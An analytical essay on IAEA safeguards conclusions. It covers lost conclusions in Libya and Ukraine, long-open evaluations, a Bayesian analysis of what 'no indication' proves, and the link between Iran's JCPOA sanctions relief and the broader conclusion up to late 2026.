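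The Secretariat named Libya and gave its reason in a part of the report that it did not propose to publish. The full text, marked for restricted distribution, later appeared on the website Arms Control Law. According to a footnote, inspectors had been unable to verify Libya's account of the "actual status" of some nuclear material at one location. Libya had declared this material under its Protocol. The IAEA wrote that this "continued inability" had reduced its ability to safeguard the material effectively. It did not say why inspectors had been unable to check. Rival authorities were fighting for control of Libya at the time.

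States mostly use the Protocol, rather than their ordinary accounts, to declare uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. The material was therefore probably uranium concentrate, which needs extensive processing before it can be used in a weapon. In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums of such concentrate, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, had disappeared from a Libyan site outside the government's control. The armed forces that controlled the area soon said they had found the drums nearby. The IAEA has not said publicly whether this was the location over which Libya lost the conclusion.

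The Secretariat did not accuse Libya of anything in 2019. It found no indication that anyone had diverted declared material, and it said it was working with Libya to restore the conclusion. Libya still did not have the conclusion for 2023, and probably did not have it for 2024 either, because the number of states with the conclusion rose by one that year and Morocco accounts for the increase.

### How much unverified material is too much?

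Inspectors could not check everything in Ukraine or Japan in 2019 either, but both countries kept the conclusion. The IAEA describes all three cases in the same report.

In Ukraine, inspectors missed one planned check, at a small research reactor in Sevastopol. The reactor site held declared nuclear material and is in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. The Secretariat reviewed everything else it knew about Ukraine, found nothing that raised a proliferation concern, and renewed the conclusion.

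In Japan, the problem was the Fukushima Daiichi power station, where three reactors melted down in 2011. By the end of 2019, inspectors had re-verified about 83 per cent of the nuclear material on the site at the time of the accident. They could not reach the material inside the three damaged reactors, so they watched for any attempt to remove it. They used cameras and radiation detectors that sent data automatically, and made frequent visits at short notice.

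The three cases suggest that the IAEA can tolerate a gap if it is brief or if inspectors can make up for it another way. At Fukushima, inspectors could not measure the damaged fuel, but they could be fairly sure that nobody had taken it away. In Libya, the gap had persisted, and the IAEA mentioned no substitute for a visit. The phrase "continued inability" suggests that the problem began before 2019, so the Secretariat may have renewed Libya's conclusion at least once despite it.

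The IAEA has published no rule for how long a gap may last or how much material it may involve, so a government in Libya's position could not have worked out in advance when it would lose the conclusion.

### Ukraine since the Russian invasion

Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukraine was not on the list of states with the broader conclusion for 2023. It was also no longer on the list of states under integrated safeguards, which had included it in 2019.

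The IAEA described the war as an unprecedented challenge for its work in Ukraine, but reported that its inspectors had still done enough "to draw the safeguards conclusion for Ukraine for 2023". The country lists show that this was the narrower conclusion, though a reader could easily mistake it for the broader one.

Ukraine has not regained the conclusion. In a June 2026 statement, the European Union regretted that Ukraine was "again" without it for 2025, but did not say where inspectors had been unable to verify declared material. The most obvious candidate is the Zaporizhzhia plant, which has six reactors and many years' worth of spent fuel, but the IAEA has kept a small team there since September 2022. The material might instead be at Sevastopol or another Russian-occupied site.

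Ukraine lost the broader conclusion because another country controlled some of its territory, even though it had cooperated with inspectors throughout and the EU had praised it for doing so. The conclusion depends on what inspectors can establish, so a government can meet all its obligations and still lose it.

This creates a problem for any agreement that gives benefits to states with the conclusion. Withdrawing a benefit from Ukraine would penalize it for Russia's occupation, but letting Ukraine keep the benefit would leave other governments relying on assurance that the IAEA could no longer give. Less is at stake with integrated safeguards, because the main consequence of losing the conclusion is more inspection.

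### Evaluations that stay open for decades

Two of the 62 states whose evaluations were still open for 2023, Libya and Ukraine, had previously received the conclusion. Forty-two of the other 60 had had a Protocol in force for at least ten years, including 16 for at least 15 years. The table shows the five that had waited longest. It combines dates from the IAEA's report for 2019 with the list in its Statement for 2023.

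| State | Protocol in force | Full years waited by the end of 2023 | Small quantities protocol in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | November 2000 | 23 | None |
| Panama | December 2001 | 22 | Current text |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | April 2003 | 20 | None |
| Mongolia | May 2003 | 20 | Old text |
| Georgia | June 2003 | 20 | None |

Mongolia's wait is probably due in large part to the old text of its small quantities protocol, which left the IAEA with little to evaluate. In 2019, Fiji, Haiti, Kyrgyzstan and Namibia also had an Additional Protocol and the old text, and none of the five states had the conclusion. Mongolia and Fiji amended their small quantities protocols in 2024, according to the IAEA, so their evaluations may now move faster.

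Missing declarations delay the conclusion for other states. The IAEA reported that 23 states sent no Additional Protocol declarations in 2019, and 16 of them had never sent any. The agency can hardly finish evaluating a country that has not yet described its nuclear activities. If all 16 were waiting for the conclusion, they made up about a quarter of the states waiting.

Most of the states that sent nothing had small quantities protocols. In a country whose only nuclear material is shielding in a hospital, one official with several other duties may be responsible for the declaration. In 2019 the IAEA began a programme to help 19 states that had not sent either a first declaration or an initial report of their nuclear material.

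Other delays could be more serious. In 2019, three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. The national authorities said these areas contained no nuclear material, but inspectors could not confirm this without going in. One of the three resolved the problem that year, and the IAEA reported significant progress with the other two. It did not name the states, so outsiders cannot tell whether they already had the conclusion or were among the 62 states then waiting for it.

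In 2023, Cyprus was the only EU member without nuclear weapons that lacked the conclusion, although its Protocol had been in force since May 2008. The IAEA has not publicly explained why. One guess is that inspectors have trouble covering the whole territory, because the government does not control the north of the island.

A state can still receive the conclusion after waiting more than 15 years. El Salvador's Protocol took effect in May 2004 and Paraguay's in September 2004. Neither country had the conclusion at the end of 2019, but both had it by 2023.

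### What can an outsider infer from "ongoing"?

The IAEA publishes the same "remained ongoing" sentence for every state on the waiting list, so that sentence alone does not show how their cases differ. In 2019 the list included both Iran and Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with no nuclear industry. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally. In March 2020, as Hiroshima for Peace recounts, the Director General told the Board of questions about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places in Iran.

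The IAEA describes the most serious cases in separate reports to the Board or in the background text to the Statement. If it has published nothing like this about a country that lacks the conclusion, the reason is more likely to be a missing declaration or a slow evaluation than a suspected weapons programme. But the IAEA may still have suspicions, since it may be questioning the government in private, and it often gives a government time to answer before telling the Board.

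The IAEA's general comments do not settle the matter either. In its report for 2019, the IAEA acknowledged problems with late information and restricted access but said it had found no indication of a proliferation concern. In the corresponding passage for 2023, it wrote only that it had been able to draw the conclusions it reported. It did not explain the change or link it to any state.

Outsiders can learn more by comparing the lists from year to year. If a state disappears from the list of broader conclusions, the IAEA must have decided to stop drawing the conclusion for it. The lists do not give the reason. For Libya, the reason came from a restricted document, and for Ukraine, from a European Union statement. If governments wanted to attach sanctions or trade benefits to the conclusion, the Secretariat would have to explain each loss, at least to them. Otherwise they could not tell a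 state that had blocked inspectors from one whose territory a foreign army had occupied.

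## How much does "no indication" prove?

When the IAEA draws the broader conclusion, it claims that it found no sign of hidden nuclear activity, that it searched well enough that it would probably have found any, and that the state therefore had none. The IAEA's own records show that it found nothing. Whether it searched well enough is a judgement, and we can be no more confident that the state had no hidden activity than we are in that judgement.

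Inspectors nearly always find something odd, so "no indication" means only that the Secretariat judged none of it to be a safeguards concern. Inspectors can also find nothing because the search was poor, as in Iraq before 1991 and in the states with old small quantities protocols.

Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes the assumption behind inferring that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity because inspectors found none. A state that breaks its agreement should leave traces, either physical or in the information available about it, and inspectors should be able to detect them. If they detect none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. The credibility of that conclusion depends on how effective the inspectors' methods are.

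### How certain does the IAEA claim to be?

The IAEA wrote in 2014 that it seeks "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the IAEA had described all safeguards conclusions as subject to uncertainty in its 2002 framework for integrated safeguards. They suggest repeating the point in the annual report. In some early annual reports, the IAEA gave a similar warning that its assurance about a state depended on the type of agreement, the cooperation of the government and operators, and its own staff and equipment.

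For declared material, the IAEA can quantify the uncertainty. Its criteria set the target chance of detecting a diversion at 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the kind of material and the purpose of the inspection. Inspectors can use this target to work out how many items to check. In a store where five of 100 containers are dummies, they would meet the 90 per cent target by opening 37 containers at random, the 50 per cent target by opening 13, and the 20 per cent target by opening five.

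Nobody can do the same calculation for hidden plants, because inspectors have no list of them to sample from. The builder can also choose a plant's location after studying how inspectors search. The IAEA publishes no detection probability for undeclared activity.

### What is a clean year worth?

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the missing figure. Suppose that 2 per cent of states of a certain kind have a hidden nuclear programme, and that the IAEA has a 50 per cent chance of detecting one in any given year and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such states, 20 have a programme, and the IAEA finds ten of them. It reports no indication for the other 990, ten of which have a programme. For a state with no indication that year, the probability of a hidden programme is therefore about 1 per cent, down from 2 per cent.

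The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the chance that the state had a hidden programme before the search, and d is the chance of detecting it during the year, then:

chance of a hidden programme after a clean year = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.02 and d = 0.5, this gives 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1 per cent. If the searches are independent, (1 − d) becomes (1 − d)ⁿ after n clean years. Five clean years would reduce the risk to about 0.06 per cent.

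Independence here means that inspectors who missed a programme this year still have a 50 per cent chance of finding it next year. They would not have that chance if they missed it for a reason that never changes. If half of all hidden programmes were in places the IAEA never has a reason to examine, such as a tunnel under an army base, and it found all the others in the first year, one clean year would again reduce the risk to about 1 per cent. Further clean years would not reduce it any more, because the IAEA would keep missing the same places.

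The table compares these two cases with one in between. All three start from a risk of 2 per cent.

| Assumption about hidden programmes | Risk after 1 clean year | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have a fresh 50% chance of finding any programme each year | 1% | 0.06% | Practically zero |
| One in five is permanently out of reach, and inspectors have a 62.5% chance each year of finding any other | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
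| Half are permanently out of reach, and inspectors find the others in the first year | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Japan has received the conclusion every year since 2004, but an outsider cannot tell from that which row applies to it. The IAEA's searches are similar from year to year. If a state evaluation group wrongly judges an acquisition path too slow to matter, it may well leave the path out again the following year. For states that already have the conclusion, the yearly plan covers only selected objectives, so inspectors may do little work on some paths in a given year.

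Other things do change. The IAEA gets new satellite images, analysts move to other jobs, and a former employee of a secret laboratory may talk to a journalist. A growing programme also needs more staff, equipment and electricity, which makes it harder to hide. The middle row is probably more realistic than either extreme, although nobody knows what share of programmes the IAEA would be unable to detect.

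Governments change too. If there were a 0.2 per cent chance each year that a government would start a hidden programme, the risk that it had one would settle at about 0.2 per cent, however many years had passed with no indication of one. This is one reason for the Secretariat to renew its judgement annually.

The result also depends heavily on the starting risk. If a country's history suggested a 20 per cent chance of a hidden programme, one clean year with the same quality of search would still leave a risk of about 11 per cent. For a country that started at 0.1 per cent, the risk would fall to 0.05 per cent. The IAEA would publish the same sentence about both countries. It does not judge governments' intentions when it maps acquisition paths, so readers have to estimate the starting risk themselves.

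### Can other governments judge the search?

Governments have little information for judging how well the IAEA searched. Hibbs and colleagues, including former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood, read in the agency's 2013 and 2014 reports that state evaluation groups use structured methods to limit errors and bias, but found no detailed account of how the groups apply them. They also wanted to know how the IAEA measures its performance in looking for undeclared material. They think member states now find it harder than in the past to be sure that a conclusion rests on enough work and careful assessment.

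They recommend that the IAEA publicly describe what each of its units does in reaching a conclusion. They also want it to explain to member states how staff corroborate outside information and what indicators staff use to assess their own effectiveness.

The IAEA has reasons for secrecy. A government planning a secret laboratory would like to know which journals the analysts read and which acquisition paths they ignore, and states give the IAEA commercial and security information in confidence. But Hibbs and colleagues are asking mainly about procedures, which they do not consider particularly sensitive. They expect governments would interfere less in the Secretariat's work if they understood it better.

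The IAEA does evaluate its own work. After the year's activities in a state, staff check whether inspectors carried out the whole plan to the planned standard and whether the plan met its objectives. Auditors from outside the Department of Safeguards periodically examine its processes, and in 2014 the department began looking for better performance indicators.

Such checks can show that inspectors completed their plan, but not that the plan would have uncovered a hidden laboratory, because nobody knows how many laboratories similar plans have missed. Publishing the procedures would therefore help governments spot careless work, but they still wouldn't know how likely inspectors are to find a hidden laboratory.

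### Do outside intelligence and staff judgement bias the findings?

Russia and several other governments were more worried about politics. In 2012, some of them warned that planning safeguards separately for each state could lead the Secretariat to biased conclusions. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, thought Russia's objections were unlikely to disappear by mid-2013.

Russia set out its case at an IAEA symposium in October 2014 (*Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014). Under the old criteria, how much inspectors did depended on the type of facility and the amount of material, so similar reactors got similar treatment in every country with the same kind of agreement. The new method leaves more to the Secretariat's discretion. Berdennikov feared that the IAEA could be used to pressure some governments and reward others for their loyalty.

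He objected in particular to two of the six state-specific factors, the state's cooperation and the IAEA's experience in the state, because both depend on the Secretariat's opinion. He also pointed out that the IAEA had fixed the six factors but given only examples of what each covered, so staff could add new considerations without asking the Board.

He was also concerned about information from third parties, whether governments, organisations or private individuals. Someone with an interest in the outcome could supply false allegations, and an intelligence service could use inspectors to check its own leads. Berdennikov wanted the Secretariat to consider such information only if the supplier had provided it officially and openly. The Secretariat would then have to disclose the source and defend the information's credibility before the Board. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American research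 institute, thought Russia's questions were good and that the IAEA had to answer them if it wanted to develop the method further.

The IAEA replies that it checks outside information before acting on it and raises any concern with the state first. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also agreed in 1995 that a government with concerns about another's compliance should take them to the IAEA, with supporting evidence.

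Berdennikov's rule would give states some protection against forged documents, but the IAEA would probably find fewer hidden plants, because a government that had to reveal how it learned of a secret site would often keep the information to itself. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, published a complaint that almost all the Board's decisions on non-compliance were based on third-party information. This seems overstated, since Romania's new government reported its predecessor's plutonium work itself, and the IAEA's own samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. But if the claim is even roughly right, it is also an argument for accepting tips, because without them the IAEA might have missed most of the known violations.

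These critics worry mostly about false accusations, but favouritism is a bigger concern for anyone relying on a clean finding. Intelligence services choose what to pass on, and they have little reason to inform on their allies. Two states could therefore receive the same conclusion even if several foreign agencies had reported on one for years and none had reported on the other.

### What the IAEA clarified between 2013 and 2015

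In its 2013 report, the IAEA said that it did not use state-specific factors to grade states. It held six technical meetings with governments between January and July 2014. In the longer report that followed, it promised that the new method would not add rights or obligations for either side or change how it interpreted existing ones. Berdennikov welcomed this promise and the assurances that the IAEA did not intend to shift inspections from one group of states to another and would not use the method to get around the lack of an Additional Protocol.

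In September 2014 the General Conference went further and agreed by consensus that the Secretariat must consult each state closely about its approach, and that the state must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. In 2015 the Conference called for state-level safeguards to follow the existing agreements strictly.

These commitments give a government some say over what inspectors do on its own territory, but it cannot check whether inspectors treated a similar country the same way, because it cannot see that country's evaluation report.

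Russia is still not satisfied. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the treaty's 2026 review conference, its representative called the state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the IAEA's leadership submits a comprehensive report for the Board to decide on. He also said the IAEA should base its conclusions only on information it is prepared to defend in open debate, but he did not repeat Berdennikov's demand that it disclose the origin of that information. The IAEA could probably follow this milder rule by treating a tip as a reason to look and then basing its conclusions on its own samples and measurements.

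### Could inspectors share the same blind spots?

Impartial staff can still all overlook the same things. Findlay's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* examines how the IAEA's organisational culture may have contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme in the decade before the Gulf War. The Iraq case resembles the bottom row of the table. Inspectors kept returning to Tuwaitha, but because they all understood their job as checking declared material, each visit that found nothing wrong added almost nothing to what they knew about the rest of the country.

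John Carlson, who used to head Australia's safeguards office, and Valeri Bytchkov raise a related concern in *Reflections on Safeguards Culture* (2022). They observe that the IAEA has well-established ideas of "safety culture" and "security culture" but no similar term for safeguards. In a later study, Bytchkov and Carlson write that before 1991 an inspector's professional culture amounted to knowing the criteria and related procedures. Inspectors now also have to understand planning for a whole state and help design new procedures. They believe these changes have made safeguards much more effective, but that the new culture is still taking shape.

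The IAEA can change its written procedures faster than its analysts' habits. If a group has settled on an innocent explanation for a strange purchase, a junior analyst may hesitate to reopen the question, and nobody outside the group would notice. The IAEA tries to prevent this by training each group in joint analysis and having colleagues review its report, but most reviewers work in the same department and may share the group's assumptions. Findlay's main example, Iraq, is more than 30 years old, and the IAEA changed its methods because of it, so it does not show how serious the problem is today.

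### Has the conclusion ever been wrong?

The Secretariat has drawn the broader conclusion more than 1,000 times since 1999, and nobody has publicly shown that a state hid significant nuclear activity while it had the conclusion. South Korea's secret experiments came to light before it first received the conclusion, and Libya lost the conclusion over material it had declared.

It is much weaker evidence than that number suggests. The conclusions cover only about 80 different states, and 20 findings about the same country are not 20 separate tests. Suppose again that 2 per cent of states have hidden programmes. In a group of 75 states, there would be a 22 per cent chance that none had one, even if the IAEA had never looked. If the share were 0.5 per cent, the chance would be 69 per cent. The lower share may be more realistic for this group, because a government with something to hide is less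 likely to accept an Additional Protocol.

The Secretariat's caution also helps keep the record clean. Only a little over half of the eligible states have the conclusion. If the Secretariat has doubts about one of the others, it can leave the evaluation open, and the state stays out of the record. This is sensible, but it means the record could stay clean even if inspectors were poor at finding well-hidden plants.

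A mistaken conclusion also cannot be counted until it comes to light. The full extent of Iraq's programme emerged after Iraq lost a war, and the world learned about South Africa's weapons because its president announced them. South Korea did not acknowledge its plutonium experiment for about two decades. The IAEA drew the conclusion for 69 to 75 states each year from 2019 to 2025, and any mistakes among those findings have had little time to surface.

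The record is evidence against cheating being common among states with the broader conclusion. If a tenth of the 75 states had hidden programmes, and half of those programmes would have become public by now, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 2 per cent. But the record cannot show how good the IAEA is at finding hidden programmes, because none is known to have existed in these states.

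The IAEA could test part of its method by giving evaluation groups files on invented countries, some with a hidden laboratory, and counting how many of the laboratories the groups found. This would measure how well analysts interpret clues, but not whether inspectors, satellites and informants would supply those clues in a real country.

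## What happened when Iran's sanctions relief was tied to the conclusion?

In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed that a round of sanctions relief would come in October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Iran. The IAEA never drew it, and the European Union kept its sanctions when the date arrived. By November 2026 inspectors could not account even for uranium that Iran had declared.

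Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU promised to lift sanctions in stages. Six days after the deal, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it and asked the IAEA's Director General to report as soon as the agency had reached the broader conclusion for Iran. That report would end several UN restrictions without a vote by the Council.

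### What would the conclusion have unlocked?

*Annex V* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the timetable. The deal took effect on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. On Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps, and much of the economic relief followed at once. The EU ended many of its economic and financial sanctions, and the United States stopped applying sanctions aimed at foreign companies that did business with Iran.

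Transition Day was to be eight years after Adoption Day or when the Director General reported the broader conclusion, whichever came first. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* gives the latest possible date as 18 October 2023.

| Party | What it owed on Transition Day |
|---|---|
| European Union | End a further group of sanctions, including some related to ballistic missiles; terminate measures it had only suspended in 2016; remove more people and organisations from its sanctions lists |
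| United States | Seek legislation to repeal or change the sanctions laws it had stopped applying in 2016; remove more people and organisations from its lists |
| Iran | Seek ratification of the Additional Protocol |

The American and Iranian governments promised only to "seek" these changes, because neither could guarantee how its legislature would vote. Until Transition Day, Iran would apply the Protocol provisionally. This order was unusual because the IAEA normally draws the broader conclusion only for a state with a Protocol in force. To bring Transition Day forward, Iran might have had to ratify the Protocol before the deal required it to seek ratification.

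The UN restrictions had their own timetable, which the conclusion could also shorten.

| UN restriction | Latest end date | Effect of an earlier broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Council approval for sales of heavy weapons to Iran; ban on arms exports from Iran; travel ban on listed people | October 2020 | Ends |
| Council approval for missile-related trade; call on Iran not to work on missiles designed to be able to carry nuclear weapons; freeze on listed assets | October 2023 | Ends |
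| Council approval for most nuclear-related trade | October 2025 | Governments need only give ten working days' notice |

The IAEA does not examine missiles or tanks when it draws the broader conclusion, which is about uranium and plutonium, yet the conclusion would have freed other governments to sell Iran those weapons. The negotiators were evidently using it as a general sign that Iran could be trusted, but they did not use it to relax the limits on Iran's nuclear work. Some of those limits would begin to ease in October 2023, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, and others ran until January 2031. Nothing in the Transition Day provisions ended any of them sooner if the IAEA drew the conclusion.

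The IAEA renews the conclusion every year, but Iran's sanctions relief required it only once. If the IAEA had drawn the conclusion for Iran in 2020 and lost the basis for it in 2021, as it did with Libya, the restrictions would not have returned automatically. A party to the deal would have had to use a separate procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which required a complaint that Iran was breaking the deal.

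### Five years of Protocol access

Iran had applied the Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It began again on Implementation Day. A month earlier, the Board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, which removed a political obstacle to the first round of relief. But to draw the broader conclusion, the Secretariat still had to satisfy itself that no undeclared material remained from that work.

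In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and began restoring its sanctions, including those on foreign companies. Iran started exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In December 2020 it enacted a law against the extra inspections, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol after just over five years. Hiroshima for Peace describes this as a response to the American withdrawal.

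During those years, inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had not declared. According to a summary by Hiroshima for Peace, the Director General told the Board about four locations, which may have been connected with a secret programme that ran from 1989 to 2003.

| Location | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|
| Turquzabad, reportedly a warehouse | Processed natural uranium, low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, and slightly depleted uranium |
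| Varamin | Processed uranium particles |
| Marivan | Processed uranium particles |
| Lavisan-Shian | No samples, because so much had been cleared away that the IAEA saw no point in a visit |

The natural uranium at Turquzabad had gone through chemical processing, so it had not come from the local soil. Uranium-236 forms when uranium is irradiated in a reactor, so some of the material had probably been in a reactor or been mixed with material that had. These findings showed that uranium, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at an undeclared place, but not that Iran was running a weapons programme in 2021. The IAEA wanted to know where the uranium or equipment was now.

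Iran mainly objected that these allegations were 20 years old and had no bearing on present risk. It also pointed out that inspectors had carried out 448 inspections in Iran in 2022, more than in Japan and Canada combined. But inspectors made those visits without the Protocol, and even a large number of visits to declared facilities could not settle what had happened to uranium from an undeclared warehouse. Japan and Canada had fewer inspections partly because the IAEA had already drawn the broader conclusion for them.

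The question still mattered despite the material's age. Uranium from 2003 would still be usable today, and the Secretariat could not draw a conclusion about all the nuclear material in Iran without knowing whether any was missing from the declarations. Iran might have settled the matter by admitting old work and handing over whatever material remained, much as South Korea did in 2004, but that would have meant admitting to more of a weapons programme it has always denied having.

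Verification then got steadily worse. Inspectors could no longer monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts, so they could not tell how many centrifuges it had. In June 2022 Iran removed the IAEA's remaining JCPOA cameras and monitoring equipment. In September 2023 it barred several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group the IAEA had assigned to Iran.

### What happened on Transition Day

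On 18 October 2023 the UN restrictions on missiles and listed assets expired on schedule, although the IAEA had not reached the broader conclusion. But the EU and the United Kingdom kept the sanctions that Annex V had scheduled them to lift that day, because Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019. Neither the United States, which had left the deal five years earlier, nor Iran, which had not ratified the Protocol, took the steps that Annex V set out for that day.

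Iran saw the Europeans as withholding sanctions relief over breaches it had committed only after the Americans withdrew their own relief. The Europeans could answer that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. Each side could describe its own step as a response to someone else's, and they could not settle the argument by the date alone.

The last remaining date was October 2025, when the resolution itself would expire, along with the procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions. Under this procedure, usually called "snapback", any party could notify the Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but Russia or China could not use a veto to stop them. France, Germany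 and the United Kingdom gave notice in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, about three weeks before the procedure would have expired. Iran disputes that they are legally in force.

### From the attacks of June 2025 to late 2026

By then, war had made the dispute much harder to resolve. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of the undeclared material, and he delivered it in May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

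The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors never saw the new plant. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

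In September 2025, the IAEA and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspectors to return to the declared sites, and inspectors visited several undamaged facilities that autumn. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution calling for information about Iran's uranium.

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA said satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. Inspectors stopped work once more and did not return until June, when Iran let them into the Bushehr nuclear power station.

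On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the finding of non-compliance behind the referral concerned the old uranium traces, although a second dispute, over access to the bombed sites, had since developed. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the IAEA's statute required the referral and that the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

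The referral was unlikely to change much, because the old UN sanctions were already back and Russia and China could veto new ones. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

In a report dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In 2023, the IAEA could still draw this narrower conclusion, which covers only declared material. Inspectors do not know whether anyone has moved the uranium or how much of it survived the bombing, so the finding is not an accusation of diversion.

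The most worrying part of the missing stock is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months. Inspectors had also lost track of about 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

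The IAEA also could not say where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that the plant existed, so this was formally a problem at a declared facility, but inspectors were almost as badly placed as if Iran had kept it secret.

Iran replied that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, but that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), blamed the attacks for the breakdown and called the IAEA's reports one-sided. The attacks explain much of the access lost since June 2025, but they cannot explain the uranium traces or the end of Protocol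 access, which both came years earlier.

### Did the fixed date weaken the incentive to earn the conclusion?

It almost certainly did. Japan and South Korea each waited about four years for the conclusion after their Protocols took effect. At that pace, Iran would have had the conclusion in early 2020 and received the Transition Day relief about 45 months early. Suppose Iranian officials saw a one-in-four chance of matching that pace and otherwise expected no conclusion before October 2023. They would then have expected their efforts to bring the relief forward by only about 11 months on average. In return, Iran would have had to answer every question about its past.

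The relief tied to the conclusion was also modest. Iran had received much of the economic benefit in January 2016, and the restrictions on heavy weapons would end in October 2020 with or without the conclusion. Transition Day would mainly have made existing relief more permanent and removed the missile restrictions.

Still, the date served a purpose, because the IAEA sets no deadline for a first conclusion and some states have waited more than 20 years. Without a date, Iran would have had to accept limits on its programme in exchange for relief that might never come, without knowing what would satisfy the Secretariat. Other governments could have prolonged the wait by making new allegations, each of which the IAEA would have had to check.

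Iraq shows what can happen when sanctions have no end date. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, including the removal of its concealed nuclear programme. Any permanent member could block that agreement. By the late 1990s, inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme and found no sign that it survived, but questions remained about chemical and biological weapons, and American officials had said that sanctions should stay while Saddam Hussein ruled, even if Iraq disarmed. Iraq therefore had little reason to expect that answering the remaining questions would bring relief, and it stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown the government, without having agreed that Iraq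 had disarmed. Searches after the invasion found no active weapons programmes. Some restrictions on Iraq's civil nuclear work lasted until December 2010.

The JCPOA's negotiators could have chosen something between the two, such as counting the eight years only while Iran applied the Protocol. Iran would then have completed about five of them by February 2021 and would have had to restore access to complete the rest. This would have rewarded Iran for keeping inspectors in the country without making it wait indefinitely for the Secretariat's judgement. But it would not have rewarded Iran for explaining the uranium traces, so some of the relief would still have had to depend on the conclusion.

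This case cannot show how strongly the early-relief clause might have influenced Iran. The deal was intact for only about 28 months before the United States withdrew, and after that Iran could no longer expect the sanctions relief the United States had promised for Transition Day. The IAEA raised most of its questions about the undeclared sites after the withdrawal, when Iran had much less to gain by answering them.

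### Could a finding have survived the political breakdown?

The United States left the deal because President Trump objected to its expiry dates and its failure to restrain Iran's missiles and regional conduct, not because inspectors had caught Iran breaking the limits. In early 2018 the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to them. A finding that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material would not have addressed Trump's objections, and an early one would have ended the UN missile restrictions sooner.

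If the IAEA had drawn the conclusion in 2017, which was unlikely, the EU would have had to end more of its sanctions, and the American government would have had to ask Congress to repeal its sanctions laws. Congress could have refused, or a later Congress could have passed new ones. European companies would still have had to choose between business in Iran and business in the United States. Iran would have had somewhat more to lose by ending Protocol access, but the largest economic benefits would probably still have disappeared.

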